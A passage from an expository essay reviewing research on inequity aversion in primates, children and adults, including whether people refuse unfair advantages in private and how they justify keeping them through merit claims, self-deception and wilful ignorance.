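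Some researchers think the animals are disappointed in the experimenter rather than in the food. In *Social disappointment explains chimpanzees' behaviour in the inequity aversion task*, Engelmann, Clift and colleagues (2017) had either a person or a machine give chimpanzees the poorer food, with or without a partner present. The chimpanzees refused the food more often when a person gave it, and the partner's presence made no difference. In a statement from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, Engelmann concluded that chimpanzees compare how someone treats them with how that individual could have treated them, rather than comparing their payoffs with others'.

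Oberliessen and Kalenscher object that this explanation requires a rather sophisticated thought from chimpanzees, who must realise that the experimenter could have done better. They add that a chimpanzee could still feel unfairly treated but blame the person rather than the other animal. This may be right, but such a feeling would give an animal no reason to refuse better treatment for itself.

Ritov and colleagues examined only the dislike of getting less. They left out trials in which the tested animal got the better food, so their analysis does not contradict the favoured chimpanzees' refusals in Texas. Disappointment with the food can't explain those refusals, because the chimpanzees were getting grapes, the best food on offer. If the finding held up in further experiments, it would be harder to explain away than the monkeys' famous protests over cucumber.

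The meta-analysis nevertheless weakens the case indirectly. Researchers had reported first-order inequity aversion many times, in several species, but Ritov and colleagues could not detect it when they pooled the data. The evidence for second-order inequity aversion is mainly one unexpected result from 16 animals. Brosnan and de Waal's explanation also needs both kinds, because they propose that a favoured animal holds back to keep its partner from objecting to inequity. If partners don't object, the favoured animal doesn't have that reason to hold back.

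This argument is weaker against the idea that favoured animals fear retaliation. A chimpanzee that is merely disappointed with its carrot may still attack a partner that has a grape, so the partner has the same reason to be careful whatever the cause of the anger.

Ritov and colleagues also take their results as evidence against the broader cooperation hypothesis, which holds that species that often cooperate with non-relatives evolved a dislike of inequity. They found no reliable effect even among the species in which other researchers had reported one, all of which are cooperative. Cooperative species may divide food by other means, including dominance.

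### Bonobos, and animals in groups

Bonobos are as closely related to us as chimpanzees are, and are often more tolerant of each other. Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025), in *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, tested six bonobos at Leipzig Zoo in a token-exchange experiment and added data from an earlier study, for nine bonobos in total. The odds that a bonobo would trade a token were about three times as high when both animals got the same poor food as when the partner got something better.

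In a second experiment, Radovanović and colleagues repeated Engelmann and colleagues' comparison of people and machines. The bonobos refused most often when a machine gave the better food to a partner, and disappointment in a person can't explain those refusals. But they showed no such reaction when a person did the same, even though a person had also handed out the food in the first experiment. The researchers have no plausible explanation for this. Only three bonobos worked with the machine, so one or two unusual animals could have produced the pattern.

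The researchers did not record these bonobos' choices when they were getting better food than a partner. In an earlier study, Verspeek and Stevens gave bonobos worse, equal or better food than their partners. According to Radovanović and colleagues, those bonobos refused more often when they got the less preferred food. This result doesn't suggest an aversion to being favoured, even though bonobos have a reputation for tolerance.

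Most of these experiments test two animals away from their group, whose other members might normally intervene or beg for food. Brosnan's *Articles* lists two recent experiments that studied inequity within a group, one with capuchins (Martínez and Brosnan, 2025) and one with chimpanzees (Martínez, Hall and colleagues, 2026). The chimpanzees' responses to getting less depended on the quality of the food and on their relationships with the group members present. Brosnan also lists work by Simmons and colleagues, which found that primates did not respond negatively when outcomes were unequal only some of the time, as is usual outside a laboratory.

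Group experiments are closer to ordinary primate life, but they make it harder to tell whether an animal is itself reluctant to be ahead. A favoured chimpanzee in a group might refuse the larger share because it has more companions it could lose and more rivals to fear. To test for a reluctance of its own, researchers would need to offer it the larger share where no other chimpanzee could reach it or see what it took.

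## Whether people still refuse when nobody can see

In human studies, experimenters can hide a participant's choice from the partner, from onlookers and, with some effort, from themselves. This lets them test whether people refuse an unfair advantage only when somebody might find out.

### Four motives and what they predict

In the Fehr–Schmidt model, people dislike unequal outcomes themselves, and their utility depends only on who gets what, so they should refuse an unfair advantage as often in private as in public. Shaw, Montinari and colleagues compare such a preference to a taste for caviar or fancy wine, which people will pay to satisfy (*Children Develop a Veil of Fairness*, 2012).

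People might instead refuse an unfair advantage to show others that they would make fair partners. Someone with only this motive should accept any advantage that stays hidden, because nobody would see them refuse it.

The psychologist Alex Shaw and others have proposed a different motive, partiality aversion. On this account, people don't much mind inequality, but they don't want to be, or to look like, someone who plays favourites. They should therefore accept an extra sweet won in a fair lottery, even in front of others, because they haven't favoured themselves by taking it. Whether they would refuse an unfair advantage in private depends on whether they mind being partial or only looking partial. Shaw and colleagues mostly emphasise the wish not to look partial.

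The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole developed an account based on self-image in papers published in 2006 and 2011. They assume that people are unsure of their own values and forget their reasons for acting, but remember what they did. People therefore judge themselves by their past behaviour, much as a stranger would, and may behave well to keep a good opinion of themselves. A stripped-down version of the idea is:

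U = own payoff + μ × P(fair | choice)

Here P(fair | choice) is how confident the person will later be that they are fair, given what they chose, and μ is how much that confidence matters to them. Take someone who is 60 per cent sure of being fair. They think a fair person would always refuse four sweets when someone else gets one, and an unfair person would refuse a quarter of the time. Refusing raises their confidence to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25), or about 86 per cent, and accepting lowers it to zero. They will refuse the four sweets if 0.86μ is above 4.

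The wish to think well of oneself restrains people even when nobody is watching. But in this version of the model, a good opinion of oneself is never worth more than μ, so people always give in to a large enough temptation. The motive also fails when people have an excuse, such as having chosen not to know what the other person gets.

| Motive | The person chooses and nobody else can know | A fair lottery decides and others can see |
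|---|---|---|
| Dislike of the unequal outcome | Refuses | Still dislikes being ahead |
| Signalling to partners | Accepts | May refuse, to impress them |
| Not wanting to look partial | Accepts | Accepts |
| Self-image | Refuses | Usually accepts |

These predictions assume that each person has a single motive, but most people probably have several. Only a dislike of the outcome, a concern for self-image or a reluctance to be partial (rather than just to appear partial) could restrain people when nobody can see.

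### When the partner does not know

In the usual Inequity Game, the two children sit face to face. McAuliffe, Blake and Warneken (2020), in *Costly fairness in children is influenced by who is watching*, varied this with 212 pairs of children aged six to nine. The deciding child chose publicly in 72 pairs, without the recipient's knowledge in 74, and privately in 66. The sweets were divided either four to one in the deciding child's favour or one each.

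The researchers' statistical model gives the odds of refusing, which are the number of refusals per acceptance. The table shows how many times higher those odds were for a four-to-one division than for an equal one. A value of 1 would mean that children did not mind being ahead.

| Age | Public | Recipient did not know | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| All children | 14 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| 6 and 7 | 8 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
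| 8 and 9 | 26 | 10 | 3.7 |

Odds ratios can make differences in behaviour seem larger than they are. Under the model, a typical girl of average age who faced the equal divisions first would refuse 43 per cent of four-to-one divisions in public, 29 per cent when the recipient did not know, and 20 per cent in private. She would also refuse between 5 and 10 per cent of equal divisions, and unfairness cannot explain those refusals. Subtracting them leaves 38 percentage points in public, 20 when the recipient did not know and 12 in private, so about a third of the aversion remained in private.

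The drop from public to private is well beyond chance. The difference between the private condition and the one with an ignorant recipient is not clearly beyond chance, so most of the effect may come from whether the recipient knows. Older children seem to have minded being ahead more than younger ones even when the recipient was ignorant, but the age differences in reactions to secrecy could easily be noise.

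The private figure of 2.7 probably reflects a real effect, because a rough calculation from the published intervals gives a range of about 1.7 to 4.4, which excludes 1. So some children gave up sweets that their partner would never have known about.

The researchers ended up with a record of every choice in the private condition, and an eight-year-old may well guess that the adults running a game will find out what happened. The private figure is therefore more likely to overstate than understate how often children would refuse if they were certain of secrecy.

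A second study, with 134 pairs of eight- and nine-year-olds, added a condition in which another child watched. The odds of refusing were about 16 times higher for unequal divisions than for equal ones in public, 7 times higher when the recipient did not know, and 5 times higher with the peer audience. The audience did not detectably increase refusals. It should have if children were refusing in order to impress possible partners, because any child their age could be one.

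Children seem to care specifically about what the child who gets less knows. They may want to avoid that child's anger or tears, or find it harder to treat someone badly to their face. If they fear that child's reaction, the restraint is external, as it may have been for the chimpanzees in Texas.

In the second study, the whole effect came from the girls. Among boys the three ratios were about 5, 4 and 5, so hiding the choice made almost no difference. Each condition had only 21 to 23 children of each sex, and girls who chose in public refused so few equal divisions that their ratio is very large and unreliable. It would still be worth knowing whether the boys really were indifferent to who could see.

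### Looking fair to the adult

Shaw and colleagues varied what the adult knew in the eraser task, in which a child and an absent child have two erasers each, and the child who is present can take a fifth or have it thrown away. When everything was in plain sight, 16 of 20 children aged six to eight had it thrown away.

In another version, the child started with one eraser in an envelope and the absent child with two. While the experimenter was out of the room, a helper gave the child an extra eraser and asked them not to tell. The experimenter then returned and offered the fifth eraser. She believed that taking it would make things equal, but it would actually put the child ahead. Only 5 of 20 children had it thrown away.

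The children may have allowed the unfairness because the helper had made them complicit in something sneaky, or because throwing away an eraser that would apparently have made things equal might have given away the secret. Shaw and colleagues therefore ran a version in which the helper secretly gave the extra eraser to the absent child, who would also get the fifth one. In this version, 12 of 20 children had the fifth eraser thrown away. They were keeping the same kind of secret but were less inclined to allow the unfairness when someone else would benefit, although the difference only bordered on significance (p = 0.055).

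A second experiment used no helper and put the erasers in envelopes, so the experimenter might have forgotten how many there were, and a child could claim to have forgotten too. The share of children who had the fifth eraser thrown away fell from 85 per cent to 45 per cent (p = 0.020). When the envelopes belonged to two absent children, the share was 80 per cent, so children could remember what was inside when they had nothing to gain from forgetting.

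Across the two experiments, 33 of 40 children gave up the eraser when their choice was visible, and 14 of 40 did so when they could take it and still look fair. Some of those 14 may not have been motivated by fairness, since a few children in Finland threw erasers away for other reasons.

The third experiment was much larger, with 566 children aged six to eleven from ten schools around Treviso in Italy. Each child had to divide a colourful highlighter pencil and an ordinary pencil between themselves and another child. They could choose directly, or toss a coin behind a screen and report the result. Of those who chose directly, 89.5 per cent took the highlighter.

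Older children were more willing to toss the coin, with 53.2 per cent of the nine- to eleven-year-olds doing so, compared with 36.9 per cent of the six- to eight-year-olds. But the children who tossed it reported winning 62.2 per cent of the time, and the older ones were no more honest than the younger. The older children were much better at looking fair but took the better pencil almost as often. Counting both those who tossed and those who simply chose, about 75 per cent of the older children ended up with it, compared with about 79 per cent of the younger ones.

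Adults often favor themselves when nobody can see. In experiments by the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues, people divided a pleasant task and a dull one between themselves and someone else. About half tossed a coin in private, and most of those still gave themselves the pleasant task.

The Italian figures can also support a kinder reading, that some children show restraint when nobody is watching. If the coin was fair and no winners pretended to have lost, half the children who tossed it lost, and about three-quarters of those losers admitted it, though nobody could have caught them lying. Some of this restraint may be reluctance to lie rather than discomfort at having the better pencil. The children who tossed the coin had also already shown that they wanted to do the fair thing, or appear to.

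Children might also have intended to be fair and changed their minds behind the screen. Shaw and colleagues can't rule this out for the coin, but in the eraser experiments children had as long to think when their choice was visible as when it was hidden.

### Advantages that come from a fair procedure

If people mind favouritism and not inequality as such, they should accept unequal results from a fair procedure, and children often do. *Procedural (in)justice in children* (Olivier, McCall and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Shaw and Olson in which children aged five to eight were willing to let one of two others have a single prize if the winner was chosen fairly. In another experiment, by Dunham and colleagues, children aged four to six preferred tossing a coin for a prize over throwing it away to keep things equal.

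Engelmann and Tomasello (2019) interpret such results as a concern for respect. In their view, children care less about how much each person gets than about whether the way it is divided shows respect for the people involved, and a procedure with equal chances treats everyone as equals. This is close to partiality aversion but has different implications for private choices. Unlike looking partial, treating someone as less than an equal doesn't require an observer, so a person who cares about respect has the same reason to hold back in secret.

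Olivier and colleagues' own experiments are evidence that appearances matter at least somewhat. They put British children into a yellow or a green group and let them pick the spinner that would decide which group's member got a prize. The spinners ranged from a certain win for one group, through equal chances, to a certain win for the other. Children aged six to eight tended to pick spinners that favoured their own group, and did so slightly more when they chose in private.

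These children were deciding for others. Li, Xu and Wang (2018) studied advantages to oneself by comparing adults who decided a division with adults who only received one. Those who decided showed the usual aversion to being ahead, but those who had no say preferred the larger share. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, the source of an advantage makes no difference. Partiality aversion and self-image can both explain the result, because accepting what somebody else has decided reveals little about the person who receives it.

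People often waste a resource when handing it out would create inequality, but Choshen-Hillel, Shaw and Caruso (2015) found that they were more willing to hand it out if this left them behind than if it left others behind. Fehr and Schmidt assume that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead, which implies the opposite. The finding fits the partiality account well, because giving the extra to someone else can't look like favouring yourself. It could also mean that people are simply generous when they have the power to be.

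Survivor guilt is evidence against partiality aversion, because survivors did not choose their luck. McAuliffe and colleagues' finding that children refused divisions set by shuffled cards as often as those an adult had picked is also evidence against it. A defender of partiality aversion can reply that shuffled cards are fair only if either child could be dealt the four sweets, and that pulling the green handle is still a choice. Neither reply is unreasonable, but a theory is difficult to test when its defenders can treat the same card game as either chance or choice.

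Partiality aversion would restrain people with power only in some cases. Someone who came out ahead through an election, a market or an inheritance may believe the procedure favoured nobody, and so feel no discomfort however far ahead they are. Those who control the procedure can also arrange one that looks fair, as the children behind the screen did with their coin.

### A signal that other children ignore

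Prétôt, Gonzalez and McAuliffe argue in *Do children use fairness to guide their decisions in partner choice* that if refusing an advantage is a signal, other people should respond to it. But the 143 children in their experiment, *Children avoid inefficient but fair partners in a cooperative game*, avoided partners who had refused. A typical child choosing between a partner who had accepted a division and one who had refused it picked the refuser about 8 per cent of the time, according to the fitted model. When children explained why they had picked a partner who had accepted, 68 per cent mentioned the sweets and 11 per cent mentioned fairness.

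The children then played a prisoner's dilemma with the partner they had picked. In this game, each player does better by being selfish, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both are selfish. Children did not cooperate more with partners who had refused an advantage or expect more cooperation from them, so they did not seem to see refusal as good evidence of trustworthiness.

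The researchers' first main reply is that the partners were absent and the children knew them only as initials on paper bags, which may have made the task feel like a puzzle about sweets. Their second is that the refusals were extreme, because refusing meant destroying five sweets to prevent a gap of three. A partner who had chosen two sweets each over a split of four and two might have appealed to the children more. Older children may have been more willing than younger ones to pick somebody who had refused an advantage, but a model without age and the type of division fitted the data better.

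Children could still be trying to look fair to adults, who praise fairness and have no stake in how the sweets are divided. That would fit the eraser experiments and explain why a peer audience made no difference. The aversion would then depend on having somebody above you whose approval you want, which an agent at the top of a hierarchy does not have.

### Adults who feel overpaid

Rivera and Tedeschi (1976) suspected that overpaid people report guilt partly out of good manners. They overpaid participants and asked some about their feelings on an ordinary questionnaire. Others answered while attached to a machine they believed could detect their true feelings. Psychologists call this trick the bogus pipeline because the machine does nothing.

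On the questionnaire, overpaid participants reported more guilt and less happiness than those who got a fair share, but when attached to the machine, they admitted to being pleased. This is a good reason to distrust people's reports of discomfort at being ahead, including those behind some of the older evidence for equity theory.

The experiment is weaker evidence that people would give nothing up, because nobody in it had to choose between money and fairness, and a person can be pleased with a windfall and still return it. People connected to the machine also still have an audience. They believe the experimenter can detect their real feelings, so they may exaggerate their pleasure to avoid looking like hypocrites.

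Choices made in private are better evidence. In another 1976 experiment, Reis and Gruzen asked people to divide a group's earnings and varied who would see the result. People divided the money more according to each person's work when the experimenter would see the result, and more equally when their co-workers would. They took more for themselves when they expected nobody to see it.

### Hiding the choice from the experimenter

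Fehr and Charness write that anonymous one-shot games rule out reputational concerns "with certainty", but this is true only among the participants. In an ordinary dictator game, the experimenter still learns what each person did, and many participants are students who might not want their professors to think they are greedy.

Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1994) used a double-blind dictator game to hide the choice from the experimenter as well. Each dictator took an unmarked envelope to a private spot. Most envelopes contained ten one-dollar bills and ten blank slips of paper the same size. The dictator removed any ten pieces, sealed the other ten in the envelope and dropped it in a box, so all the returned envelopes were equally thick. A few envelopes had contained only blank paper from the start, so an envelope returned without money did not prove that anyone had been selfish.

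About 64 per cent of these dictators left nothing, and only about 8 per cent left $4 or more. In an ordinary $10 dictator game that other researchers ran around the same time, about a fifth gave nothing. On these figures, most of what looks like fairness in the laboratory is an attempt to look good to the experimenter.

Later evidence makes the effect look smaller. Bolton, Katok and Zwick (1998) also compared games with and without anonymity from the experimenter, and found no real difference. They and others have pointed out that elaborate secrecy may influence people. If participants have to carry an envelope to a private spot and are told repeatedly that no one will ever know, they may conclude that the experimenter expects them to keep the money.

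Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson (2018) combined 134 effects from studies of whether being observed makes people more prosocial. They found a small average correlation of 0.14, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.18. The effect was larger in laboratories and when somebody was present to watch. The average covers all kinds of helpful behaviour, so it is only a rough guide to whether people will refuse an advantage.

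Koch and Normann (2008) found perhaps the best evidence of an internal motive. They compared a standard double-blind dictator game with one in which the recipients didn't know where the money had come from, or even that there was an experiment. These recipients could not have felt disappointment, gratitude or anger toward the dictator. Dictators gave about as much in both versions. So people who still give when the experimenter can't see them don't seem to do so for the recipient's opinion.

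### Leaving quietly

Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) had participants in a dictator game decide how to divide $10 with another person, then told them they could take $9 and leave instead. If they left, the other person would get nothing and would never hear about the game. About a third of the participants took the $9.

In the Fehr–Schmidt model, nobody should leave. Leaving is worth 9 − 9β, while staying and keeping everything is worth 10 − 10β, which is higher for any β below 1. Keeping $9 and giving $1 is worth 9 − 8β, which beats leaving for any β above zero. Those who left therefore paid a dollar for something other than money or equality, probably to keep the other person ignorant.

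In a second experiment, some dictators were paired with recipients who would never learn where their money had come from, even if the dictator stayed. Only one of those 24 dictators paid to leave. So people were not paying mainly to ease their own conscience, which would have troubled them equally in both versions.

One reply is that people left to avoid the guilt of disappointing the recipient, not to protect their image. A recipient who has never heard of the game expects nothing, so leaving disappoints no one. The experiment can't separate this motive from a wish not to look greedy. But both depend on what other people know, so neither would restrain an agent that can keep them ignorant. People's willingness to pay for that ignorance is perhaps more worrying, since a powerful agent could afford a great deal of it.

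Andreoni and Bernheim (2009) also found that people exploit what others can't know. In their experiment, chance sometimes overrode the dictator's choice and left the recipient with little or nothing, and the recipient couldn't tell whether this had happened. As chance became more likely to intervene, more dictators chose that same low amount and fewer split the money equally. Their stinginess could pass for bad luck, much as Bob's theft could pass for Ann's when either could have stolen Cleo's two dollars.

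### People who did not know they were in an experiment

Even in a perfectly anonymous study, participants know that they are being studied and that someone will eventually look at the results. Winking and Mizer (2013) avoided this by running a dictator game at bus stops in Las Vegas. A man gave a stranger some casino chips, saying he was in a hurry to leave town and had no time to cash them. Another man, also working for the researchers, stood nearby. In one version, the first man mentioned that the stranger could split the chips with the other man.

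Nobody shared anything, even when someone suggested it. People who were told it was an experiment shared about as much as people do in laboratories. If this were the only such study, one might conclude that the fairness economists have measured for decades appears only when people know they are being studied.

But the situation differed from a laboratory in other ways. A person handed a gift in the street may think the giver chose them, and so may see it as theirs. Splitting casino chips with a stranger at a bus stop is also awkward, and could look like the start of a scam. And the choice was not private, because the other man was standing there. His presence did not make people share, which is strange if concern for social image explains most fairness. People may worry about their image only when they think a norm applies, and there is no obvious norm about sharing casino chips that a stranger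 gave you.

Stoop (2014) ran a dictator game in the Netherlands with money in envelopes, and some participants did not know it was an experiment. They were as generous as those who knew, and non-students were as generous as students. Together, the two studies suggest that people who don't know they are being studied can be either completely selfish or as fair as in the laboratory, so the situation seems to matter more than whether they know.

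### What is left in private

A minority of people still hold back when others can't see. In the children's experiments, about a third of the aversion to four-to-one divisions remained when the children chose in private, 14 of 40 children gave up an eraser they could have taken while looking fair, and perhaps three-quarters of the Italian children who lost the coin toss admitted it. Among adults, about a third of the dictators in the strictest laboratory game left something in the envelope. The adults were giving rather than refusing, so almost all the evidence on whether people will privately give something up to avoid an unfair advantage comes from children offered small prizes.

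Some of these people may have suspected that somebody was watching. Shaw and colleagues raise this possibility about their own results, and cite research suggesting that even double-blind procedures may not convince people that they are unobserved. Even a slight suspicion can make refusing worthwhile. If taking £10 would lose someone goodwill worth £1,000 when discovered, refusing is the better choice whenever the chance of discovery is above 1 per cent, and few participants can be 99 per cent sure that the experimenter won't find out.

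Natural selection may also have built this caution into people. Our ancestors rarely did anything that nobody could ever discover, and losing their reputation would usually have harmed them more than missing a meal. Shaw and colleagues mention the economist Robert Frank's argument that the best way to convince others that you are fair may be to be fair. If so, a motive that evolved to protect people's reputations could now restrain them in private, even when they aren't thinking about reputation. That motive would still be an internal restraint, unlike a conscious calculation that one might get caught.

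Habit is harder to rule out than suspicion. People who have split things evenly in front of others all their lives may do it in private without thinking. Researchers could test this by having people make the same private choice many times for real money. A habit should weaken as they learn that taking more has no consequences, while a dislike of the unequal outcome should not. Experiments with a single choice, or a dozen in quick succession, give people little time to learn this, but someone who holds power unobserved for years has enough.

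It is therefore fairly safe to say that people still show some restraint when their partner can't see, and reasonably likely that they show some when the experimenter can't either. It is much less certain that discomfort at being ahead is the reason. The adults with the envelopes may have acted out of kindness, the honest coin-tossers may have hated lying, and the children who refused sweets in private may have thought the adults would find out.

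## How people justify keeping an advantage

Someone who would refuse an unfair advantage even in private may still keep one if they believe it is fair or never find out how it harms others. They can do this without disliking unfairness any less. People often have good reasons to consider an advantage fair, so it is hard to tell an honest principle from an excuse.

### Money that people have earned

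In the usual dictator game, the experimenter provides the money. In *Hardnose the Dictator*, Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom (2002) had dictators earn it first by answering exam questions. When not even the experimenter could see what each dictator chose, about 95 per cent gave nothing, compared with about 60 per cent in earlier experiments with unearned money. Fehr and Charness report that dictators also keep more when they earn only the role of dictator, by doing well in a quiz.

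These dictators may have sincerely thought the money was theirs, and so seen no unfair advantage to dislike. Or they may have always wanted to keep it and welcomed a reason to. One way to tell which is to ask people who have nothing to gain.

In *Fair Shares* (Konow 2000), pairs of students prepared letters for mailing at 50 cents a letter. A third student, the spectator, divided each pair's earnings and received a fixed fee, so had nothing to gain from how the money was split. When the form showed only how many letters each student had prepared and the total earned, 79 per cent of spectators divided the money in exact proportion to the letters. In another version, both students prepared ten letters, but the experimenter arbitrarily credited one of them at a higher rate. Most spectators (87.5 per cent) ignored the difference in rates and split the money equally.

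In *Fairness Across the World*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) gave a similar choice to more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Each person was a spectator who could move money between a worker with $6 and another with nothing. The $6 had gone to the winner of a lottery in some cases and to the more productive worker in others. The researchers measured inequality on a scale from 0 ($3 each) to 100 ($6 and nothing). According to Fehr and Charness, spectators left inequality 26 points higher on average when it came from productivity rather than the lottery, which widens the gap between the two workers by about $1.56. Making redistribution wasteful, so that the richer worker lost $2 for every $1 the poorer one gained, raised inequality by only 5 points.

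Many people accept inequality on principle when it is earned, but this principle is not universal. Some people also consider luck a fair source of advantage, so they need no excuse for keeping what they gain by it. In Canada, Australia and Portugal, spectators accepted 50 to 60 points more inequality when it came from productivity rather than luck. In India and China the source made almost no difference, because almost three-quarters of spectators let the lottery winner keep the money too, compared with 10 to 15 per cent in Canada, Australia and Norway.

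*Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) also reports that richer people are more inclined than poorer people in the same country to reward merit. Richer people may have seen effort rewarded, or they may favor the principle because it suits them. Although spectators gain nothing from dividing a stranger's $6, rich ones still have something to gain from the idea that people deserve what they earn.

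Studies of spectators also can't show how many people would reward merit at a cost to themselves. Fehr and Charness describe a study in which people who were selfish with unearned money were just as selfish when someone else had performed better. Among inequality-averse people, 60 per cent took performance into account, for example by conceding more to a better performer, and 40 per cent always chose equality. Merit can therefore weaken restraint in most of the people who dislike being ahead.

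### When merit favours the other person

If merit is a principle, people should respect it even when it works against them, and to some extent they do. When students in Konow's experiment divided their own joint earnings, they took more than their share on average, but they took about 68 cents less for every dollar less they deserved.

In 1973, Gerold Mikula found more generous behaviour among pairs of Austrian army recruits. When better performers had done 62.5 per cent of the work and got to divide the money, they took only 54.5 per cent of it. Worse performers, who had done 37.5 per cent, took 42.7 per cent when they divided it. Both took less than the principle most favourable to them would have allowed. Konow suspects that this generosity came from the procedure, which involved fictional partners and small rewards. In the later experiments reported in *The Flexible Fairness*, people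 gave more weight to performance when they had done better than their partner than when they had done worse.

Kandul and Nikolaychuk (2023), in *I win it's fair, you win it's not*, tested this asymmetry with an achievement that depended only on luck. Two people each guessed which of 19 beads on a necklace a computer had picked at random. In one version the better guesser became the dictator and divided €5, and in another the worse guesser did. A third group got their roles by random draw.

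Dictators gave €1.69 on average after the random draw, €1.31 when they had won the role with the better guess, and €1.71 when they had won it with the worse guess. People in the worse-guess version said that the person who did not get to decide deserved the role slightly more, but dictators gave that person about the same as after the random draw. Dictators seemed to treat a lucky guess as merit only when it was their own. With 129 participants, the fall to €1.31 is only suggestive (p = 0.039 on a one-sided test, or about 0.08 on the usual two-sided one).

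Even impartial people can mistake a head start for merit. Fehr and Charness review several studies in which spectators judged workers by their performance, although the workers had faced unequal opportunities. Most spectators made no allowance for this, even after receiving credible information that the disadvantaged workers would have done much better on equal terms. Someone who gains an early advantage unfairly and then uses it to outperform others may look deserving to a neutral judge, and can come to the same view without being unusually prone to self-deception.

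### Revising one's idea of a fair share

Konow also tested whether people change their view of what is fair once they have something to gain. In this part of the experiment, each student and their partner prepared ten letters and earned $10 between them. The experimenter credited the student at a higher rate than the partner, told both in writing that the difference was arbitrary, and let the student divide the $10. Then, without warning, Konow asked the same student to divide the $10 of another pair, whose members had been credited at the same two rates.

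About half the students were fair to their partner. Those who took more than half kept $7.32 on average, and then gave $5.91 to the stranger who had been credited at the high rate. Spectators who had never been dictators gave that person $5.08. These students gained nothing from giving more, so they seem to have partly convinced themselves that the higher rate meant something. One wrote afterwards, "I believed that I was getting more money for a reason."

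On these averages, the students would also allow a stranger 91 cents of the extra $2.32, or about 39 per cent. Konow instead calculates a percentage for each person and gets an average of 57 per cent, but from only 17 people whose choices fitted his theory. Nine of them gave the stranger exactly what they had taken for themselves. They may have believed that amount was fair or, as one of the paper's referees suggested, wanted to look consistent to the experimenter.

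Konow explains the results with cognitive dissonance, the unpleasant tension people feel when their desires and beliefs conflict. They can reduce it by taking less or by changing what they believe is fair. A simplified version of his model is:

U = y − k(y − f)²/2 − m(f − h)²/2

Here y is what the person takes, f is what they believe is fair, and h is what they would consider fair with nothing at stake. The strength of their discomfort at taking more than f is k, and m is how hard they find it to deceive themselves. They do best by believing that h + 1/m is fair and taking 1/k more than that. If they are dividing £10 and h is £5, k is 1 and m is 0.5, they will persuade themselves that £7 is fair and take £8.

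Stronger discomfort brings the £8 down towards £7, but no further, because even someone who can't bear to take more than their fair share can revise their belief about what that share is. In Konow's full model, where each extra pound is worth slightly less than the last, people with stronger discomfort also revise their beliefs further, since they have more reason to persuade themselves that a larger share is fair.

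Some people sincerely believe that everyone may keep what they are credited with, lucky or not, and these students may have been among them. Someone with this belief would also give more to the high-rate stranger, so Konow's second choice does not distinguish them from a self-deceiver. The spectators' choices do, because students who happened to become dictators were no more likely than spectators to have held the belief beforehand, and very few spectators acted on it.

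Konow also describes experiments by Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues in which people read about a lawsuit based on a real trial, then negotiated a settlement as plaintiff or defendant, with real money at stake. Each side thought an outcome in its own favour was fair and remembered more of the arguments for its own case. Other participants learned their side only after reading the case and saying what was fair. They agreed more about fairness and settled more often and more quickly.

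### Winners who think the game was fair

Molina, Bucca and Macy (2019), in *It's not just how the game is played*, randomly assigned people to unequal positions in a card game whose rules could favour one player. Winners judged the game fairer than losers did. In a summary with the same title on TheScienceBreaker, the researchers say that the rules influenced these judgements only when the bias was blatant. Otherwise, whether a person had won or lost mattered most.

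Players got their positions by chance, so the winners can't simply have been people who already had a more relaxed idea of fairness. But the gap between winners' and losers' views doesn't show which group was biased. Losers may have exaggerated the unfairness as much as winners played it down, and only people who watched without playing could provide a neutral standard. Players could also call the game fair without giving anything up, so the experiment doesn't show whether the winners would have given anything back.

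The researchers warn against applying the results directly to inequality in society, though they suspect the bias may be greater there. Luck is less visible in a career than in a card game, where players can see that it matters, and it is easier to explain away. People who can explain away their luck have less reason to feel the guilt about privilege that some affluent people report.

### Choosing not to know

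People can also avoid discomfort by not finding out whether they are hurting anybody. The best-known test is by Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*. Some of their participants chose between two options with all the payoffs in view:

- A gave the chooser $6 and the other person $1.
- B gave them $5 each.

Of these participants, 74 per cent chose B and gave up a dollar. Participants in the other group saw their own payoffs but not the other person's. They knew there was an even chance that the other person's payoffs were swapped, so that A gave that person $5 and B gave $1, which made A better for both people. They could click a button to find out for free which version they were playing.

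In the Fehr–Schmidt model, a person should prefer B to A in the first version if their β is above 0.2, since A is worth 6 − 5β to them and B is worth 5. The same people should click the button to look, because they can then choose B when it helps the other person and A when it doesn't, which is worth 5.5 − 0.5β on average. Choosing A without looking is worth 6 − 3β, which is less whenever β is above 0.2. So at least 74 per cent should have looked, but 44 per cent did not.

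In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, a comment on the experiment, Larson and Capra (2009) tested whether people had just been too lazy or impatient to click. They had people open one of two folders, one marked as revealing the payoffs and the other as not revealing them, so that looking took no more effort than not looking.

| | Dana and colleagues | Larson and Capra |
|---|---|---|
| Chose $5 each with the payoffs in view | 74% | 78% |
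| Chose $5 each in the same game with the payoffs hidden at first | 37% | 22% |
| Did not look | 44% | 53% |

In both experiments, everyone who did not look when the payoffs conflicted chose A. But Larson and Capra's percentages of 78 and 22 are only seven and two people out of nine. Their experiment was also less anonymous than they intended. Participants put the other person's money in a box unobserved, but had to sign for the amount they kept, giving a university or social security number.

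Later research confirms the effect but suggests it is usually smaller. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. Forty per cent avoided information they could easily have had, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when people were given it. The drop in the original experiment was 37 points.

How many people avoid the information depends heavily on how the study is set up. In *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, Grossman and Hua (2025) found rates from 16 to 73 per cent across 14 studies. Far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to actively choose to, and fewer still when the information appeared unless they declined it. Studies in Norway, studies of donations and studies of trust games have found no effect. Some people simply fail to pay attention, and a few avoid learning what generosity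 will cost them so that they will still be generous.

The reply that earned inequality is fair is less convincing here, because someone who believes that people deserve what they earn has to know what the others earned, and so has a reason to look. A better defence is that people cannot investigate the consequences of everything they do, and are not to blame for leaving some unexamined.

Researchers can test whether this defence is an excuse by comparing how often people look when the answer might oblige them to give something up and when it could not. People who are busy or inattentive should look equally often in both cases. Grossman and Hua report that people readily look when ignorance no longer gives them an excuse to be selfish. This is the best evidence that many of those who don't look are avoiding an obligation, perhaps to keep a good opinion of themselves. *Do I Really Want to Know?*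 also links the choice to ignore consequences with measures of cognitive dissonance.

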